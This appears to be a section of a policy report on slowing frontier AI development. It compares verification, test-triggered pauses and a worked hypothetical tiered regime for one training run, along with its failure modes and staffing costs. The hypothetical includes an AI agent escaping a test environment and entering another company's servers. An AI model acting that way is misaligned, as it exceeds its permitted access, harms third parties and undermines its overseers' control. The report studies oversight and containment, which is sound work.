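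An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, supports a different approach, which is to give safety work more compute without slowing capabilities research. In the model, a laboratory can take the extra compute from its customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from research gives safety workers longer to prepare for each capability, but customers wait longer for better models.

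Taking compute for safety work from customers sacrifices less than taking it from research when customers would benefit greatly from finishing the period of rapid progress. Otherwise, it makes sense to take compute from research as well. In Gan's baseline case, early safety work using compute taken from customers cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or an assumed 25% chance to 14%. Cutting capabilities research too improves neither result by more than one percentage point. This is a reason to consider a minimum safety budget before a slowdown. But Gan assumed both the starting risks and how much each unit of compute improves safety, and the two sides disagree most about the second assumption.

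The clearest advantage of a complete halt is that it is easier to verify. An inspector can use a meter to confirm that a cluster is drawing no power and therefore isn't training anything. Targeted oversight allows the chips to train models, so the inspector must establish that the operator declared the run, that the run went as described, and that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart distinguish the task of confirming that nobody is carrying out a large training run from that of confirming that a model evaluation is authentic.

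Few people propose switching off every chip, though. A ban on new training that lets existing models answer users loses some of this advantage, because inspectors would have to distinguish answering users from training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) still describes such a pause as relatively simple to enforce, for example by requiring companies to devote all their compute to customers. MIRI's treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, which is harder to police because a researcher can do it without a large cluster. Its inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

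Dean and Larsen's cap would be at least as hard to verify as most oversight, because an auditor would have to judge what each computing job is for. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s could hide 66,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 44 days.

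A worldwide halt would need China's consent. In its first response, after Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for one as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. Singer thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. An equal percentage cap would roughly do that by preserving the American advantage in chips.

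Cooperation on safety without a slowdown requires less of both countries. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) presents it as the realistic option because the United States could benefit without trusting China or slowing its own development. But if the two countries wanted to verify each other's tests, they would need some of the same access to data centres as they would to verify a slowdown. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that it could widen the scope for cooperation, but their paper does not commit either government to anything.

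Competing US companies might also need help agreeing to slow down. Leicht and Singer note that the president may be able to use antitrust law to stop them from coordinating. A law that set the same limit for all of them would avoid this problem.

Whether one country can slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Parrack argues that the United States has room for a moderate slowdown because its main advantage is in chips, which give it about nine times China's computing power. If China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, an American laboratory could match that research with half a unit. That would leave the United States with 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times China's 0.5.

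The UN panel's estimate of leading supercomputers implies an advantage closer to five to one. By the same calculation, the United States would have nine times as much compute for other uses, still a large margin. The argument is weaker if China can pool its chips while American companies compete with one another, or if export controls fail. It is stronger because Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow China too. A country with a large lead in chips could therefore begin a moderate slowdown alone, but it could not maintain a complete halt for decades.

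### Why oversight may change too little

Targeted oversight is easier to adopt partly because it requires less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators will change much at companies that admit them voluntarily, because the evaluators lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, and argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there.

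A law could provide that backing, but it would not close the pay gap. The objection is weaker where officials can restrict a model, as they can in the EU and could under the FRONTIER Act.

Officials with that power might still use it too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe or stop development. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had built a model that would fail the audit.

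Westover's other main argument is that auditors might end up approving dangerous development. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to let work continue. This could happen even if they were as critical as METR, which accepted Anthropic's low risk rating in October despite finding the evidence inadequate.

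Reports may also be too infrequent. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) asks what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier's report only every six months. If cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would grow by a factor of about 2.4 between reports.

Some forecasts imply that even the first round of oversight would come too late. One co-author of *Analyzing SB 27* gives May 2027 as the median date for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and the others expect it later that year. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. If these forecasts are right, a crude limit imposed soon would be more useful than a careful examination that starts after the main danger has appeared. If they are several years too early, governments have time to train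 examiners and improve their tests, and an early halt would delay useful products for much less benefit.

A slowdown does not reveal whether models have become safer. Leicht warns that halting progress and later resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. Westover, who favours slowing down immediately, would use the time to improve security, work on alignment and develop a science of risk assessment. Without better tests, officials would have no good way to decide when to end the slowdown.

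### Letting test results trigger a pause

Oversight and slowing development can support each other. A bad test result could slow development, and good evidence could allow it to resume. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a version of this for rival governments, which would agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes so that each knows in advance what should make the other stop. Leicht would combine compute limits, safety standards for models, and speed limits, introducing them one after another.

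A government could also use test results to adjust the pace of development gradually. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves no more than 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share, so that they gained little by using that share to advance capabilities. Officials would measure the abilities of frontier models and raise or lower the minimums accordingly. At the extreme, they could require companies to give all their compute to customers, which would pause work on improving models without shutting down the service.

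The trigger for stopping work has to be set well below the level that officials consider too dangerous. Suppose that level is a score of 100 on a hacking test, and scores double every 4.7 months. If testing takes one month and stopping the work takes another, a model that scores 75 when testing begins will be followed by work that reaches about 100 before it stops. If progress were twice as fast, the trigger would have to be about 55. Officials would need to set it lower still to allow for abilities that the test missed.

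A low trigger causes more false alarms, so the first response could be modest. Officials might lengthen the waiting period or lower the cap on capabilities research while examiners retested the model, and order a full pause only if the second result was also bad. They could order a full pause immediately if a model had already escaped or caused serious harm.

They would also need a rule for inconclusive results. Under a stricter rule than the FRONTIER Act's, the government would have to show that a model had crossed the agreed trigger, and the developer would then have to show that it was safe to continue. Since safety is hard to prove, this could turn a short pause into a long one. An independent body could review the evidence at fixed intervals and lift some limits before others, for example by allowing the developer to sell the model before allowing it to use the model to build a successor.

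Both the trigger and the pause depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Larsen and Dean argue that almost any slowdown would benefit from verified reports of compute use, because a company could otherwise follow the rules on some of its chips and hide the rest. Auditors could begin checking these reports before a government had decided whether to limit anything. Starting early would help because a company that had never logged its jobs would need time to begin, and auditors would then need time to learn where its logs were wrong.

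## A tiered regime worked through for one training cluster

The table compares the main cases. The FRONTIER Act and the treaty inspections are still proposals, and the 2023 order is no longer in force.

| Case | Trigger | When outsiders step in | What they can see | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Before and during training | The company's own reports | Nobody on site | None |
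| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notice near the start of training; further checks at any time after that | Documents, then the model and its weights | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | At release, after incidents, and every three months for internal use | Company reports; internal records for the Illinois auditor | State officials, plus an auditor in Illinois | None; fines only |
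| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; more duties with revenue and spending | Continuously for the largest developers | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A licensed verifier | Commerce Secretary, for 45 days and then 90 at a time |
| US testing order of 2026 | A classified hacking benchmark | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The model, by agreement | Security agencies | None in the order |
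| Britain's AISI | The institute's choice of leading models | Before and after release | The model, by agreement | Government testers | None |
| METR at Anthropic | The company's invitation | Continuously | Internal tools and records | A nonprofit | None; can publish |
| Treaty inspections | Size of cluster | During training | Chips, cables, power use and logs | Foreign or international inspectors | Depends on the treaty |

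In each case, a few developers or sites get most of the attention. Outside the treaty proposals, the examiners rely on the developer for most of their evidence. The cases differ most in whether the people who see the evidence can act on it. METR has some of the deepest access but cannot stop anything. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but a developer does not need its approval to release one. None of the laws in force provides for inspecting a training cluster.

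AISI says companies give it privileged access to their development approaches, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

### An illustrative regime

The illustrative regime below combines parts of these cases, and no government has adopted it. In 2024, Belfield sketched a similar sequence for domestic regulation: risk assessments before large training runs, stricter security, audits of data centres, and then a government decision on release.

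One national agency runs all three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | A cluster with a peak speed of 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second (about 24,000 H100s), or a planned run above 10^25 operations | Registration, notice of the run, regular usage reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Middle | A run above 10^25 operations by a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development in three years | Published risk assessments for all the company's advanced models, and audits by a team that the agency assigns |
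| Top | A run above 10^26 operations, a site with 100,000 H100s, or a model that government testers find as dangerous as those at the frontier | Inspections, tests during training, and a government decision before internal use and before release |

The lower tier covers any single cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in four months. The middle tier has a spending test but no revenue test, so it includes a well-funded new company with no sales. Inspections depend on the size of the site, so an operator cannot avoid them by declaring a small training run.

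Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. In this regime, the agency reviews the thresholds every year and can raise or lower them.

### One run from registration to release

A hypothetical developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes about 87 days and costs $375 million at the rental price used earlier. Training is due to start on 1 March and end on 26 May. The developer has already spent more than $1 billion on AI, so all three tiers apply.

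The data centre's owner first registers the site's location, ownership, number of chips and network layout, on 1 December. The agency's registrar has 30 days to accept the entry or order a correction, and compares it with satellite images, the site's power connection and the chip maker's sales records. Inspectors also check a random sample of 59 chips.

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law also create registers, but these list companies and their owners rather than clusters. The bill would fine a large developer $10,000 a day for operating without registration. In Illinois, the fine can be $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster. Renting this cluster costs about $4.3 million a day, so neither fine would matter much. The agency in this example can also forbid training at an unregistered site.

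On 8 February, the developer gives notice of the training run, three weeks before it starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what such a notice could contain: the dates, the expected compute and capabilities, a description of the data, the cluster's location, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long.

Officials can check these figures against one another. Suppose the developer declares a model with one trillion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data. The standard shortcut gives 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, which matches the figure based on chips. If the developer declared only 20 trillion tokens, training would take 35 days on the cluster, and officials would ask how the chips were used for the other 52 days.

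The agency's head of notices has 14 days to reply. The agency can delay the run if the figures do not agree or the security plan is inadequate, but not because the model might be dangerous. Belfield would eventually go further and have regulators approve each frontier run in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The security check alone could be demanding. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

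Training passes 10^26 operations on 29 March. The developer saves a checkpoint, and the agency's testers have 14 days to examine it while training continues. They receive a version without safeguards and may train it further, because an unfinished model may not yet show all it could do. By the time they report on 12 April, the developer has trained the model for another 4.8 × 10^25 operations, so the results are somewhat out of date.

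The chief tester can let training continue, require tighter security, or pause the run if the result crosses a limit the agency published in advance. The testers examine a second checkpoint from 27 April, when training passes 2 × 10^26 operations. Meanwhile, inspectors repeat 30 of the run's 1,000 parts, chosen at random, to confirm that the chips did the declared work.

The audit team has worked inside the company since February and reports on 26 May, the day training ends. It has read internal records, interviewed staff and checked whether the company monitors its own AI agents. The next steps follow the US House text of the FRONTIER Act. The auditors must describe any limits on what they could see. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems they found, and the auditors then have seven more days to comment. The agency's director then decides whether the fixes are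 good enough.

Until 16 June, the developer may use the finished model only for safety testing. By that date the director must decide on internal use, based on the audit, the two checkpoint tests and three weeks of tests on the finished model. The director might let engineers ask the model questions but not allow it to work unsupervised on its successor. If the agency misses the deadline, internal use begins under the developer's published plan. A slow agency cannot hold up the company indefinitely, but a dangerous model might come into use because officials were late.

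The director has another 30 days, until 16 July, to decide on release. The testers now concentrate on the safeguards, which can be quick to test. The New York Times reports that AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. The director can approve the release, require stronger safeguards, or refuse if the evidence shows that the model crosses a published limit and its safeguards fail. If the evidence is inconclusive, the director can extend the deadline once, by 30 days, and must then either approve the release or show that the model is dangerous.

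The developer releases the model 51 days after training ends, which is close to Anthropic's practice with Mythos Preview. The three-week wait before the developer's engineers can use the model for ordinary work is a larger change.

On 1 September an AI agent running the model escapes a test environment and enters another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, but the agency's definition of an incident does not require injury, so the developer must report it by 4 September. The director can restrict the model immediately but must defend the order in court within five days, using the agent's activity logs. The auditors have seven days to say whether their earlier findings still hold.

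The FRONTIER Act would allow an order to cover only certain uses of a model, and would require the order to state the conditions for lifting it. The director could therefore suspend agents with internet access while ordinary customers kept using the chatbot. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That is more than twice the daily cost of renting the cluster.

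### Four ways it could fail

Suppose the developer understates its compute, declaring 9 × 10^25 operations while planning to use 3 × 10^26. The declared run would take 26 days, but the actual run would keep the chips busy for 87. The lower tier's usage reports should show officials the extra 61 days. To check the reports, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, a method Belfield describes. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run.

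The developer might say the chips were serving customers. Top-tier inspectors could probably check this, since they visit the site whatever training the company has declared. But the developer could spread the run over five rented clusters of 20,000 H100s, each too small to require registration. Middle-tier auditors might notice the rental bills. If the developer rented the chips through a front company, all three tiers could miss the run unless an employee or a cloud provider reported it.

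The second failure is a capable model below the compute threshold. If a leading company trains a frontier model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the middle tier still covers it, because the company's duties extend to all its advanced models. The top tier applies only if government testers find the model dangerous enough. The US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a voluntary process in which developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies for testing. The agency could make this request compulsory for middle-tier companies.

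None of the tiers would cover a distilled model that a 30-person firm trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. Government testers could examine it after release, but by then anyone could have copied the weights. The American centre examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after its release, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

A disputed test result is harder to resolve. Suppose government testers see the model complete a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, while the developer's team sees no successes in ten. Luck could explain the difference. A model with a 15% success rate has about a 20% chance of failing all ten attempts and about an 18% chance of succeeding at least three times. The two teams may also have given the model different amounts of computing power. AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate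 a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The director could order a third team to make 40 attempts with an agreed budget, and could postpone the release decision by 14 days. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding.

The third team should be independent of both sides. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the 2026 order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the testing standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. If the third team confirmed the danger, the top tier would allow the model to be held back, but the middle tier would allow only publication of the disagreement. An ability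 that all three teams missed would go undetected in every tier.

The fourth failure occurs when a developer moves abroad. If it moves its headquarters but still sells to customers in the country, the agency can keep applying all its rules on notice, audits and release, as the EU does with foreign companies. If it also moves the training run, the agency can no longer register or inspect the cluster unless the other country cooperates. Without that cooperation, the agency would have to rely on the developer's records and on tests of the finished model.

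A developer that also stops selling in the country escapes all three tiers. The FRONTIER Act would extend a stop order to affiliates, successors and modified versions of the model, so a developer could not lawfully avoid the order by transferring the model to a sister company. American officials would still struggle to enforce the order against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. A new cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion at $30,000 a chip, so a developer would hesitate to move to a country that could not import replacements.

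For most countries, the leading developers are already abroad. Kelly reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to AISI. The illustrative regime would let Britain put a condition on sales but would give it no right to enter an American data centre.

### How many people it would need

AISI is the best guide to the size of the testing team, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a well-equipped American centre would cost $84 million a year, including $38.3 million for developing tests, running them and monitoring the field. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, the $38.3 million would pay for about 110 people.

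| Job | Basis for the estimate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and running tests | AISI and IFP | 110 |
| Auditing inside companies | Six people each, like METR's team at Anthropic, for 5 to 12 companies | 30–72 |
| Inspecting sites | 20 sites, four visits a year, two weeks' work for five people per visit | 20 |
| Register, notices, incidents and legal work | An assumption, with no close precedent | 25 |
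| Support | One person for every six to ten specialists, IFP's ratio | 19–38 |
| **Total** | | **About 205–265** |

With IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing power, this comes to between $93 million and $120 million a year, or about a quarter to a third of the computing cost of the imagined run. That is several times the American centre's budget, which IFP puts at $15 million including a temporary loan. But FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year even without inspectors.

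The estimate of $6 million to $8 million a year for computing power is probably too low, because repeating 3% of this one training run would cost about $11 million. The agency would have to charge developers for such checks or own a cluster. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law already provide for fees to cover administrative costs, and a 3% charge would not deter a company that can afford a $375 million run.

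The testing staff would also have to grow if the number of new models above 10^26 operations doubled between 2026 and 2028, as the median forecast suggests. It would not have to double, because IFP expects a test to last for years before it needs a major update. About 40 of the 110 people in IFP's budget run tests and monitor the field, so twice as many new models might require about 40 more people.

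Finding these people may be harder than paying them. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, The New York Times reports. AISI, the American centre and the EU's evaluation unit all need similar specialists, so a new agency of this size would probably hire some of its first staff from them.
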